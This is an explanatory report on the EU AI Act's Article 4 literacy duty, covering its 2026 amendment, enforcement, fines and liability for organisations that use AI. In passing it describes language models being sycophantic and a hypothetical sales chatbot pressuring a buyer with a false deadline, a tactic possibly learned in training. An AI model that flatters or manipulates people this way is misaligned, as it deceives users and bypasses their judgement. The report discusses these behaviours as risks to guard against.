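# AI literacy duties on organisations that use AI, and whether training users works

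## What AI literacy duties are meant to prevent

An AI literacy duty legally requires an organisation to help the people who work with AI on its behalf understand what they are using. The main example is Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, the EU was the first jurisdiction to impose a binding duty of this kind across the economy. Other governments have mostly relied on school programmes, voluntary courses and partnerships with technology companies. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 softened the EU duty, so organisations must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

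The duty falls on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a law firm whose clerks draft with it is a deployer. The deployer can be someone other than the person typing the questions. When a customer uses a bank's customer-service chatbot, the bank is probably the deployer because it controls how the chatbot responds, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

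The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The definition includes "affected persons", such as a job applicant scored by an AI system, but the duty to take measures covers only an organisation's own staff and others who operate or use AI for it, such as contractors.

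### Why regulate what users know

Safety law usually regulates the product. To make lifts safer, for example, a regulator writes rules for lifts rather than training passengers. Much of the AI Act follows that pattern. But in an office, an AI system typically produces a draft, a score or a recommendation, and its effect depends on what somebody does with it. An invented paragraph does no harm if the reader deletes it, but considerable harm if she files it in court. General-purpose chatbots add a difficulty because their providers cannot foresee every use. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool that answers every kind of question can also give a false impression of competence in all of them.

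The European Parliament and the Council of the EU wrote in the preamble to the 2024 AI Act that literacy can include knowing how to interpret a system's output. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers, from 2025, presents the literacy duty in Article 4 as a support for the Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight. Both requirements concern high-risk systems, which are those in categories under stricter rules, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Transparency means that providers must give deployers information about the system. Human oversight means that people are assigned to monitor the system and to disregard, override or stop it when needed. Neither helps much if the person in charge cannot understand the information or recognise a bad result.

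The same guidance describes Article 4 as protecting affected persons indirectly. This is probably the better argument for a legal duty, because a firm's AI mistakes often harm somebody else, such as a rejected applicant, a patient or the other side in a lawsuit. A firm that bore all the harm itself would have reason enough to train its staff. Even so, the European Parliament and Council of the EU concluded in the amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and weighed most on smaller ones. They still called literacy a strategic priority whatever the law requires.

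### Four ways for AI use to go wrong

In 2025 the Utah Court of Appeals received a petition that a law clerk had prepared with ChatGPT. According to Deseret News' *Utah attorneys sanctioned by appeals court for using AI* (2025), several of the cases it cited did not exist or had no bearing on the dispute, and opposing counsel could find one of them only by asking ChatGPT. Richard Bednar, the lawyer who signed the petition, had trusted that someone else had checked the citations. The court ordered him to pay the other side's fees for answering the petition, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal-access charity.

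This is overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, and is usually unintentional. Trust makes it more likely, but so do a heavy workload and the wish to save time, so someone who thinks poorly of chatbots can still overrely on one when busy.

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at about 712, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had grown to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. Most concern fake citations, but The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes fabricated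 police testimony.

These figures count only the mistakes that somebody caught, and they can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period. Litigants also have an opponent with every reason to check their references, which most office workers don't. Ibrahim and colleagues looked more broadly, using three language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found that cases involving overreliance had risen as AI spread and had made up a sustained share of the total over the decade to 2025. They also concede that hard evidence of harm from wrong chatbot output remains thin and often consists of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of good ways to measure overreliance.

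Underreliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting AI output that is right. For example, an accounts clerk whose software once wrongly flagged an invoice as a duplicate might ignore the next flag, which is correct, and the company would pay twice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace underreliance to past errors by the machine, people's inflated view of their own ability and a general discomfort with automation. A training course that merely frightens people may replace overreliance with underreliance. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

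Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. For example, a recruiter thinks an application is strong, then sees that the screening tool scored it low and rejects it without a second look. If the low score is correct, the bias does no harm in that case. Overreliance is an act rather than a tendency, and it has other causes too, such as an interface that makes acceptance effortless or a manager who treats the system as the authority.

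Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their considered judgement. Suppose a supplier's sales chatbot falsely tells a purchasing officer that a discount will expire within the hour, and she signs. The supplier may have written that tactic into the chatbot's instructions, or the system may have learned it in training because it closed sales. Either way, the system, or someone using it, is influencing her. Overreliance, by contrast, can happen without anyone intending it. Nobody involved in the Utah petition wanted to fool the court, and the error got through because nobody checked.

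Overreliance and manipulation can overlap in practice. Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users more than the facts warrant, and Ibrahim and colleagues list this as a cause of overreliance. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's warm assurance that her argument is sound may simply be overrelying on a flattering tool. If a company had tuned the chatbot to flatter her into buying something, the case would look much more like manipulation.

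The AI Act bans only some manipulation, broadly the use of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In the preamble, the legislators acknowledge that people who are aware of such a technique may still be deceived by it or unable to resist it, so AI literacy alone may not protect them.

### The chain from law to less harm

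A literacy duty is meant to reduce harm indirectly. The law leads an employer to adopt some measure, such as a course or a set of guidelines. Staff learn from it, they change how they work, and fewer people are harmed as a result. Each of these four steps can fail, and the sections below examine them.

For the duty to work, the law must first get employers to act. According to the Utah Court of Appeals' opinion in *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), Bednar's firm had no AI policy and had never raised the subject with its staff, even informally. It adopted a policy only after the court had begun proceedings over the fake citations. The firm was not under a literacy duty like the EU's, so the case can't show whether such a duty works, but it illustrates the situation the EU duty is meant to end. Whether the duty succeeds depends on how many employers act on a law that leaves the choice of measures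 to them.

An employer can also document its AI literacy measures without knowing whether staff learned anything from them. The Commission's 2025 guidance warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions would in many cases be ineffective and insufficient, but it also confirmed that employers have no obligation to measure what their employees know. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes a similar line on the amended duty in its *AI literacy* guidance. It recommends that organisations record the type, content and length of their measures and who took part, and that they evaluate the measures regularly, but the law does not oblige them to guarantee a result. Interface notes that a completion record can show that a measure took place, while some form of assessment could show whether understanding improved.

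The third link, from learning to behaviour, looks weak in the Utah case. Lawyers there already had a duty to ensure their filings were accurate, and Bednar accepted responsibility for breaching it. He knew without a course that citations must be real, but he did not know that a clerk was using ChatGPT, and he lacked the habit of checking the citations himself before he signed.

Even when training changes how people behave, it may not reduce harm. Staff may start to reject good output along with bad, or focus on trivial slips and miss a serious error. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems become more capable, their mistakes become harder to detect because everything around the mistake is convincing. People who learned to check output by spotting clumsy errors may catch few of these later ones.

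### Three meanings of "literacy"

Whether learning turns into behaviour depends a good deal on what the learning consists of, and people use "literacy" for at least three things.

AI literacy can mean knowing facts about AI, such as that a language model writes fluent text and sometimes hallucinates, meaning it presents invented material as fact. The Commission asked for roughly this in its 2025 guidance, saying that a company whose employees use ChatGPT for advertising copy or translation should tell them about specific risks such as hallucination. An organisation can teach these facts in a short talk and test them with a quiz.

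AI literacy can also mean being able to check the output. Checking a legal citation requires knowing where to look up the case, reading it, and judging whether it supports the point. Most of that skill is legal, so an experienced lawyer who has never heard of hallucination may immediately notice a mistake in a paragraph on Utah contract law that someone who knows all about hallucination may miss.

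Users also have to actually check the model's answers on an ordinary working day, with a deadline. Ibrahim and colleagues describe people as having limited time and attention. When a task requires more than they have, they may rely on the model's answer without verifying it, and skilled professionals do this too. People use chatbots to save time, so they are under pressure to skip checks that use up that time, such as an hour spent verifying forty citations.

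The Act defines AI literacy as skills, knowledge and understanding, which covers knowing the facts and being able to check output, but not whether anyone does check. Interface's proposed scheme for employers is tied more closely to the work people do. Everyone would need general awareness, people whose jobs require AI would need to be able to interpret and verify its output, and those who operate or oversee high-risk systems would need the competence to monitor and override them. But the records it suggests are of training and competence, and a competent person in a hurry can still sign the petition without checking it. Of the three meanings of AI literacy, only checking in practice stops a false citation from reaching a judge, and it is the hardest for an employer to observe.

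### The alternative: building the protection in

A design-side safeguard is a feature of the model, the interface or the workflow meant to prevent harm without depending on what the user has been taught. Two American federal judges gave an example in October 2025, after their staff had used generative AI to draft court orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi now requires his staff to print every case that a draft cites and attach the copies to the final version. A clerk who has never heard of hallucination will still discover that a cited case does not exist when trying to print it.

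The printout rule exposes invented cases, but it does not catch a real case that the draft misdescribes unless somebody reads the printout. Wingate also requires a second, independent review of every draft, but the quality of that review depends on what the reviewer knows and whether they have time to use that knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend educating users as well as changing models and interfaces, but warn that education may bring diminishing returns where the system's design encourages people to overrely on it.

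## What Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 was a single sentence in the 2024 AI Act and now has three paragraphs. The old wording, which Interface quotes, required providers and deployers to take measures, "to their best extent", to give their staff and others who operated or used AI for them a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. The current text, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the EU's consolidated version, requires the same organisations to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" in the same people. It adds that organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

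The rest of the old sentence remains, so organisations must still take into account people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. For example, an insurer whose clerks draft claims letters with AI should plan differently for a trainee than for someone with twenty years in claims, and should remember that the letters go to people who have just had an accident. The definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56) is also unchanged.

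The two added paragraphs place duties on public bodies. The Commission and the Member States must help organisations meet their duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The AI Board, an advisory body with a representative from each Member State, must adopt recommendations.

### How the duty survived

The softer wording is a compromise with a proposal that would have ended the duty on organisations. The Commission submitted that proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), less than ten months after Article 4 began to apply. It kept the phrase "sufficient level" but would have required the Commission and Member States to "encourage" providers and deployers to take measures, instead of requiring providers and deployers to take them.

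The Commission explained its proposal to national delegates in December, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It called the existing duty "vaguely formulated" and noted that firms could still be fined for breaching it. In the preamble to the proposal, it added that the duty was ineffective because one solution could not suit every organisation, and that compliance burdened smaller firms most.

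Delegates asked whether the Commission had considered anything less drastic. *Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026), a further set of slides from January, records its answers. The Commission said that deleting Article 4 would have diminished the role of literacy in the Act, and that spelling out the duty was difficult because suitable measures vary so much with an organisation's size, sector and systems. It also said that keeping the duty without sanctions would probably have undermined its purpose. This last answer seems inconsistent with the proposal itself, since encouragement carries no sanctions either. The Commission expected existing literacy programmes to continue, and noted that the separate training rule for deployers of high-risk systems would stay.

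The EU's data protection authorities disagreed. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended keeping the duty on providers and deployers. They wrote that any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, they reasoned that literacy helps people understand AI, raises ethical and social awareness, and enables people to protect fundamental rights and support compliance. A practical argument also supports their position, since a government course can explain hallucination, but only the employer knows which tool its recruiters use and what that tool tends to get wrong.

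The Council, which represents the national governments, kept the Commission's voluntary model. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) dates the Council's position to 13 March 2026 and Parliament's to 26 March. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a negotiating document from May, sets the two institutions' texts side by side. The Council added recommendations from the AI Board with "non-binding common objectives", and noted that providers and deployers of high-risk systems had training duties under other articles. Its preamble presented encouragement as a complement to those duties, so in the Council's view the law would remain binding where the risks were greatest.

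Literacy was "a central point of contention" in Parliament, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). Parliament accepted that the old duty burdened small firms, but in its preamble it attributed the burden to "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level" of literacy. Its text therefore required organisations to "support the improvement" of literacy but did not require them to guarantee a specific level for anyone. Parliament also wanted the Commission to issue guidance on the duty. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it also wanted the Commission and Member States to encourage AI literacy in society at large.

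Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) dates the talks to 6 May and the approval by the Member States' ambassadors to 13 May. Parliament got its main demand, a binding duty on organisations, though "improvement" became "development". The Council got the Board's recommendations included, but its reminder about high-risk systems was dropped. Practical examples replaced the general guidance Parliament had wanted, and its clause on society at large was removed from the article. Parliament adopted the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

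| Version | Who must act | What they must do | Level of literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Providers and deployers | Take measures "to their best extent" | "Sufficient" |
| Commission, November 2025 | Commission and Member States | Encourage providers and deployers to take measures | "Sufficient", as an aim |
| Council, March 2026 | Commission and Member States | Encourage providers and deployers, within their respective roles, to take measures | "Sufficient", as an aim |
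| Parliament, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support improvement | None guaranteed |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support development | None guaranteed |

In the final preamble, the legislators dropped the Commission's claim that the old duty had been ineffective. They kept the claim about the burden on smaller firms, citing "data" but giving no figure. Enforcement was not due to start until August 2026, so there had been little chance to find out whether the old duty worked.

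### Was the old duty already a duty of means?

Lawyers distinguish a duty of means, which requires a suitable effort, from a duty of result, which requires an outcome. A surgeon usually has a duty of means, to treat the patient competently, while a courier who promises delivery by noon has a duty of result. If Article 4 had imposed a duty of result, an employer would have breached it whenever a member of staff remained insufficiently literate in AI, however good the training.

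The 2024 text required only "measures", and only "to their best extent". The law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* read this as a duty of best efforts, and the Commission's 2025 guidance referred to the article's "best effort provisions". An employer would have had a good defence if it had done everything feasible to train a clerk who still didn't understand the tool. The new sentence about guarantees therefore mostly confirms what was already the better reading.

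The legislators nevertheless justified the change by describing Article 4 as stricter than it was. They wrote in the amendment's preamble that it obliged organisations "to ensure AI literacy of their staff", leaving out the qualifier "to their best extent". Some firms may also have read the duty that way, and a firm worried about fines would have had reason to.

The amendment did remove the target of a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. Nobody had defined that level, but a regulator could still measure an employer's effort against it. The amendment also reduced the effort required, since "to their best extent" suggests doing all that one reasonably can, while "support" could describe quite modest help.

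Suppose an insurer shows its clerks a half-hour video on AI, then learns from complaints that they are still sending customers invented policy terms. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that the clerks' literacy was plainly insufficient and that an insurer with a training department could have done more. Under the new wording, the insurer can reply that the video supported the development of literacy and that the law requires no particular level. The regulator would have to argue that the video was the wrong measure for these clerks and this tool. That is harder to argue, but still possible, because the insurer must take its staff's knowledge and the context into account.

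Dropping the target may also disadvantage employers. Under the old text, a company staffed by experienced AI developers could argue that its people were already sufficiently literate. The Commission largely agreed in its 2025 guidance, answering "normally yes" when asked whether such people needed no further action, though it told employers to check whether the developers also understood the legal and ethical side. A duty to support "development" sets no level of literacy at which an employer can stop. Read literally, it applies to experts too, although an employer can take their expertise into account and do very little.

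### Is doing nothing a breach? Is one email?

An organisation that takes no measures to support AI literacy breaches Article 4, which still uses "shall". The sentence about guarantees limits the results an employer must achieve, but it does not remove the requirement to act. The Bundesnetzagentur confirms that the duty applies to organisations of any size and in any sector.

Whether one email is enough depends on what it says and on the organisation. For example, suppose a bakery has four employees, one of whom uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The owner emails her to say that the chatbot can invent facts, that she must check prices and allergens against the recipe book, and that she should not paste in customers' details. This email takes account of what she does, what could go wrong and who might be harmed. Article 4 probably requires no more than this at first, though the owner might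 have to write again if the bakery adopted a different tool.

Suppose a bank emails all its staff "Please use AI responsibly", and some of them use an AI system to assess loan applications. The email is a measure of sorts, but it ignores the differences between staff, the system's particular weaknesses and the applicants being assessed, all of which Article 4 requires the bank to consider. It probably falls short of even the softer duty. It also contains less information than the system's instructions, and in the Commission's view even those would often be too little.

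The word "development" also suggests that the duty continues over time. The Bundesnetzagentur describes literacy as an ongoing process that organisations should update as the technology changes, and it expects their choice of measures to be "plausible and understandable". An email sent in February 2025 about the chatbots then in use would be weak evidence of literacy in the systems a firm uses now.

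It is less clear whether an optional course that nobody attends satisfies Article 4. Under the 2024 wording, an employer doing its best would have had to find out why people stayed away. The current wording arguably allows the employer to offer the course and let people decide whether to attend. But an employer that knows nobody attends can hardly claim that the course supports anyone's development. The better reading is probably that a measure must have a realistic prospect of helping when the employer adopts it, and that the employer cannot keep relying on it after it has visibly failed. The text does not settle the question, so it will remain open until a court rules on it.

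### Whom the duty covers

The Act covers deployers established in the EU and those elsewhere whose AI output is used in the EU. A consultancy in Chicago that drafts a market study with AI for a client in Lyon may therefore have to take AI literacy measures for its own analysts. The Act does not cover some systems, including those used exclusively for military purposes and those developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

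It is difficult to say who counts as staff, or as one of the "other persons" who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf. A freelance translator who works alone and uses a chatbot for paying clients is a deployer, because the definition includes individuals and excludes only personal, non-professional use. Yet she has no staff, and nobody else uses AI for her. Read literally, Article 4 seems to give her no one to train, because it lists the people whose literacy a deployer must support and the deployer is not on the list. The Act's definition of AI literacy does name deployers among those who need it, so one could argue that she must train herself, but the literal reading seems stronger. If she hires an assistant who uses the chatbot, she must then take measures to support his AI literacy.

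The translator may also be owed this duty by a publisher. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counts freelancers among the people acting on an organisation's behalf, and the Commission's 2025 guidance includes people "broadly under the organisational remit", such as contractors and service providers. If a publisher gives her access to its own AI translation tool and tells her how to use it, the publisher is the deployer and she uses the system on its behalf. If she delivers a finished translation made with her own subscription, the publisher looks more like a customer buying a text. Many arrangements fall between these two, such as when the publisher tells her to use a tool that she pays for. In the Commission's view, a contractor's people need the skills their task requires, just as employees do. Whether the contract should require them to prove they have those skills depends on the system and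 its risks.

The deployer is harder to identify when staff use chatbots that their employer has not approved. An employer is the deployer only if it uses the system "under its authority". If a paralegal secretly drafts a client letter in her personal chatbot account, the firm controls her work but not the tool. The exemption for personal, non-professional use does not fit, because she is using the chatbot for work. Either the firm is the deployer or, oddly, she is. A firm that knows about the practice and tolerates it will struggle to deny that the use is under its authority. A firm that bans unapproved tools and enforces the ban has a much better argument that it is not the deployer.

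Most firms will not need to resolve this question. A firm that has approved even one AI tool is a deployer with a duty to support its users' literacy, and telling them which tools they may use and why is an obvious part of that duty. The employer at risk is one that has neither approved nor banned any AI tools and has never asked whether its staff use them. The Bundesnetzagentur advises firms to start by finding out who uses which systems and for what, which is what the lawyer in the Utah case would have needed to know about his clerk.

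A customer who talks to a bank's chatbot is not, in the ordinary sense, using AI on the bank's behalf. In 2025, however, the Commission included "a client" among its examples of other persons covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubted the example, writing that it "remains to be seen" why an organisation would be responsible for its clients' AI literacy, and advised firms to concentrate on people within their control. The example makes sense if a client operates a system for the firm, say by entering data into a shared tool under the firm's instructions, but a customer asking about an overdraft is not doing that. The bank must still consider customers when it decides what the staff who run the chatbot need to know, for instance that customers in debt may take the chatbot's suggestions as advice.

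Article 4 also applies to organisations that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A wholesaler, for example, might use an agent that compares suppliers and reorders stock every night, with no employee reading the results. The wholesaler is still a deployer, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy. It must support the AI literacy of the people who chose the agent, set its spending limit and connected it to the ordering system, because they deal with its operation on the wholesaler's behalf.

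Article 4 does not require anyone to watch the agent. Other parts of the Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but stock ordering is unlikely to be high-risk. The wholesaler could therefore train its purchasing manager well, comply with Article 4 and still leave a faulty agent running all night. A literacy duty relies on people who see the output and can act on it, so it offers less protection as organisations remove those people from the process.

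### The people on whom organisations use AI

The definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56) mentions affected persons, but a definition creates no duty, and Article 4 does not require organisations to teach them. For example, a landlord who screens tenants' applications with AI must consider the tenants when deciding what to teach his letting agents, because they are persons "on whom the AI systems are to be used", but he does not have to teach the tenants themselves.

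Parliament's clause on AI literacy in society would have brought people like the tenant into Article 4, at least through public encouragement of their AI literacy. Since it was dropped, they have had to rely on schools, public campaigns and general education policy. In November 2026 the governments of the Member States approved conclusions which, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026), stress that citizens at every stage of life need the skills to engage critically and responsibly with AI. Council conclusions state a political position and do not entitle the tenant to anything from her landlord.

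### What the Commission, the Member States and the AI Board owe

Paragraph 2 obliges the Commission and the Member States to "support and facilitate" organisations' efforts, particularly those of small and medium-sized enterprises. The preamble mentions training opportunities, information and the exchange of good practice. Some of this support existed before the amendment. The Commission's 2025 guidance pointed small firms to a network of 251 European Digital Innovation Hubs, and the Bundesnetzagentur lists about 100 instructors in a German network who advise smaller companies on AI.

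The Commission has a more specific obligation to publish the practical examples on the AI Act's Single Information Platform, a website it opened in October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The Commission updated its questions and answers on the day the new wording took effect, but a month later Interface still listed practical examples among the priorities for policymakers.

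The Commission has an older "living repository" of literacy practices submitted by organisations, but it is a poor substitute for the examples of how to comply called for in paragraph 2. The Commission warns that copying a practice from the repository brings no presumption of compliance, and that publishing a practice does not mean it has endorsed or evaluated it. It also collected the practices before the duty changed. A small firm can find ideas there, but no assurance that any of them would satisfy a regulator.

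The AI Board also seems not to have issued its recommendations yet. It has met at least twice since the amendment. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) describes a September meeting about enforcement, the next steps in applying the Act and a cybersecurity plan. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes the November meeting as a discussion of the latest technological and policy developments. Neither summary mentions recommendations on literacy. Article 4 sets no deadline for the recommendations or the examples, so neither body is formally late.

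When the recommendations arrive, they will guide governments more than firms. According to the preamble, the Board's common objectives are meant to help the Commission and Member States meet their own obligation. The negotiators' draft of 8 May also tied the objectives to that obligation by referring to paragraph 2, on public support, but the final article refers to paragraph 1, on the duty of providers and deployers. This change might encourage a regulator to consult the objectives when judging whether a firm's measures were sensible, but they would not bind the firm, because recommendations are not binding in EU law.

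The Board must also take European competence frameworks into account. The preamble gives as examples the EU's digital competence framework for citizens and an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Interface points out that the schools framework defines literacy for pupils and teachers rather than for the workforce. It will therefore be of little help to a company deciding what its credit analysts need to know. The company must still meet its duty under paragraph 1, whether or not the Commission and the Board have carried out theirs.

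## How the duty is enforced and what organisations do to comply

The European Commission says that national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, supervise and enforce Article 4. The Commission's 2025 guidance, which the vendor SAIG quotes on its website, said the rules on supervision and enforcement would apply from 2 August 2026. This meant that no authority could enforce the duty under the Act during the first eighteen months it applied to employers.

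Germany's implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect a few days early, on 29 July 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was now a market surveillance authority for AI and the central point for complaints about breaches of the Act. The law allows the authorities to inspect business premises during working hours. It also extends Germany's whistleblower statute to breaches of the AI Act, so a clerk could use that statute to report that her employer has never told anyone how its claims chatbot goes wrong.

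Routine inspections of training records seem unlikely. In *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, an article for the German news service Tagesspiegel Background, Moraht (2026) reported that the federal government planned no extra posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's services and platforms area despite its new tasks, and described a huge gap between its staff and its calculated need. In its own announcement, the regulator says it will monitor bans, transparency rules and AI in sensitive areas such as worker management, and mentions AI literacy only as something it helps companies with. Complaints and damaging incidents will probably prompt most of the questions employers get about training.

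By early December 2026 the German authorities had held these powers for about four months, too short a time to judge how they will use them. The public record may be incomplete even later. Member States must report their fines under the Act to the Commission every year, but an authority that tells a firm to train its clerks without fining it need not include the case.

### Does a breach carry a fine?

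Published advice conflicts on the penalty for breaching Article 4 of the AI Act. RTR, the Austrian telecoms and broadcasting regulator, writes that the Act itself prescribes no administrative penalty, which is correct for ordinary employers. SAIG, however, tells its readers that a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 99 of the Act sets fines at three levels. Companies that engage in a banned practice, such as harmful manipulation, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching certain other listed provisions, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one.

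Article 4 does not appear at any of these levels. SAIG places it among "deployer obligations", but the only deployer obligations on the list are those under Article 26, which deals with high-risk systems. In July 2026 the legislators added responsibilities along the AI supply chain to the list, but not Article 4.

A Member State can fill the gap by creating its own fine. Article 99(1) obliges each state to lay down penalties and other enforcement measures, and the amendment widened their reach from "infringements" to "any infringement" of the Act. Under the new wording, a state would struggle to justify having no means of enforcing Article 4. But those means can be warnings or other non-monetary measures, so a fine is not compulsory. The Commission told national delegates in December 2025 that firms could still face fines over literacy, but this could be true only in countries that had chosen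 to create them.

German law sets fines of up to €50,000 for certain breaches that the AI Act leaves to member states, such as withholding documents from an authority or failing to give an affected person an explanation of a decision. The list of breaches omits Article 4, even though it refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024, when Article 4 still contained the stricter duty. Public bodies in Germany face no fines under the Act. In the Netherlands, the implementing bill was open for public consultation until 1 June 2026, according to SAIG.

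Even without a fine, a German authority can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. The financial regulator BaFin, which supervises AI that insurers and banks use directly in their regulated business, has particularly strong powers because an objection or a lawsuit does not suspend its orders. If BaFin ordered an insurer to train its claims staff, the insurer would have to begin even while contesting the order in court.

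A few companies can be fined at EU level. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now has sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. *Article 75c*, added by the amendment, lets it impose fines at the €15 million or 3% level for breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. On that wording, OpenAI could face such a fine for neglecting the AI literacy of the staff who run ChatGPT, but a bank whose clerks use ChatGPT could not, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU left other deployers under national supervision. The difference may be accidental, since the legislators did not mention literacy when explaining the AI Office's powers, though they discussed inspections, commitments and the rights of the accused.

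### How missing training can still cost money

Poor training can increase a company's fine for breaking another rule. When an authority sets a fine, Article 99 requires it to consider whether the company was negligent and what organisational measures it had in place. If a retailer breaks the Act's transparency rules because nobody told its web team about them, the fine is for that breach, but the lack of training counts against the retailer when the authority sets the amount.

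The EU AI Act sets no fine for an organisation that admits it has provided no training. But an organisation that answers a regulator's request with an attendance list for a course that never took place risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will apply to organisations that use recruitment tools or the Act's other listed high-risk systems. It includes rules on the competence of the people who oversee these systems, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. An employer could then be fined for letting untrained staff oversee a recruitment tool.

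A firm accused of breaching Article 4 might also argue that the article does not cover its system. Cabral (2025), in an article for the blog EU Law Analysis, noted that the definition of AI literacy refers to people's "respective rights and obligations" under the Act. He argued that for many ordinary systems the Act creates no other rights or obligations, so the definition has nothing to refer to and Article 4 does not apply. This reading would exempt much everyday software, and the regulators do not share it. RTR applies the duty equally to all systems and risk categories, and the Bundesnetzagentur expressly includes general-purpose chatbots. The reading also seems weak, since one can take account of somebody's obligations even when they are few. No court has yet decided the question, and the amendment did not change the definition.

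### Liability once someone is harmed

A customer may challenge an employer's training before a regulator does. RTR explains that Article 4 clarifies the duty of care that businesses owe when they use AI, so if insufficient literacy causes damage, an injured party can cite the article as proof that the business had to provide suitable training. The Bundesnetzagentur still warns organisations, after the amendment, that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results.

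Suppose a customer's roof leaks and he asks his insurer what to do. A clerk asks a chatbot, which invents a rule that he must not repair anything until an inspector has visited. She tells him this, he waits, and the water ruins the floor below. To recover the cost of the floor in a claim based on the lack of training, he would have to show that the insurer should have trained the clerk, that it did not, and that training would have prevented the damage.

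Article 4 helps him most with the first of these, because the insurer can no longer argue that nobody expected it to train its staff. Whether training would have prevented the loss is much harder to prove. The insurer could reply that a clerk with forty letters to answer would have sent this one even after training, and the experimental evidence may give that argument some support.

The customer often will not need to rely on missing training, because under section 1313a of the Austrian Civil Code, which RTR cites, a business answers for the people through whom it performs its contracts. If the clerk was careless, the insurer pays even if she has a training certificate on file. Missing training matters most when she was not careless by any ordinary standard, because the fault is then the employer's own. For example, she may have had no reason to know that the chatbot could make up a rule.

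RTR wrote its guidance before the amendment, and an insurer could now argue that it never had to bring the clerk up to any particular level of AI literacy. But the ordinary duty of care existed before the AI Act and does not depend on the wording of Article 4, so a judge could still ask what a sensible insurer would have told its clerks.

### What regulators ask for

The regulators' guidance is not binding, but it shows what employers should expect to discuss if a regulator contacts them. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the Commission advised in 2025 that internal records of training and other initiatives are enough and that nobody needs a certificate. The Bundesnetzagentur's advice, which has three "cornerstones", is more detailed and takes account of the July 2026 amendment.

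An organisation first identifies its AI literacy needs by finding out who works with which systems and for what purpose, and by considering the risks and opportunities. It then designs measures that suit its people, its systems and its role as provider or deployer, and decides who is responsible for what. Lastly, it records and evaluates the measures, and provides refresher training when the systems or their uses change.

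The regulator suggests teaching the basics of data and AI first, then covering the systems in use and their legal classification, and finally training people for specific roles. It says this outline is neither binding nor exhaustive.

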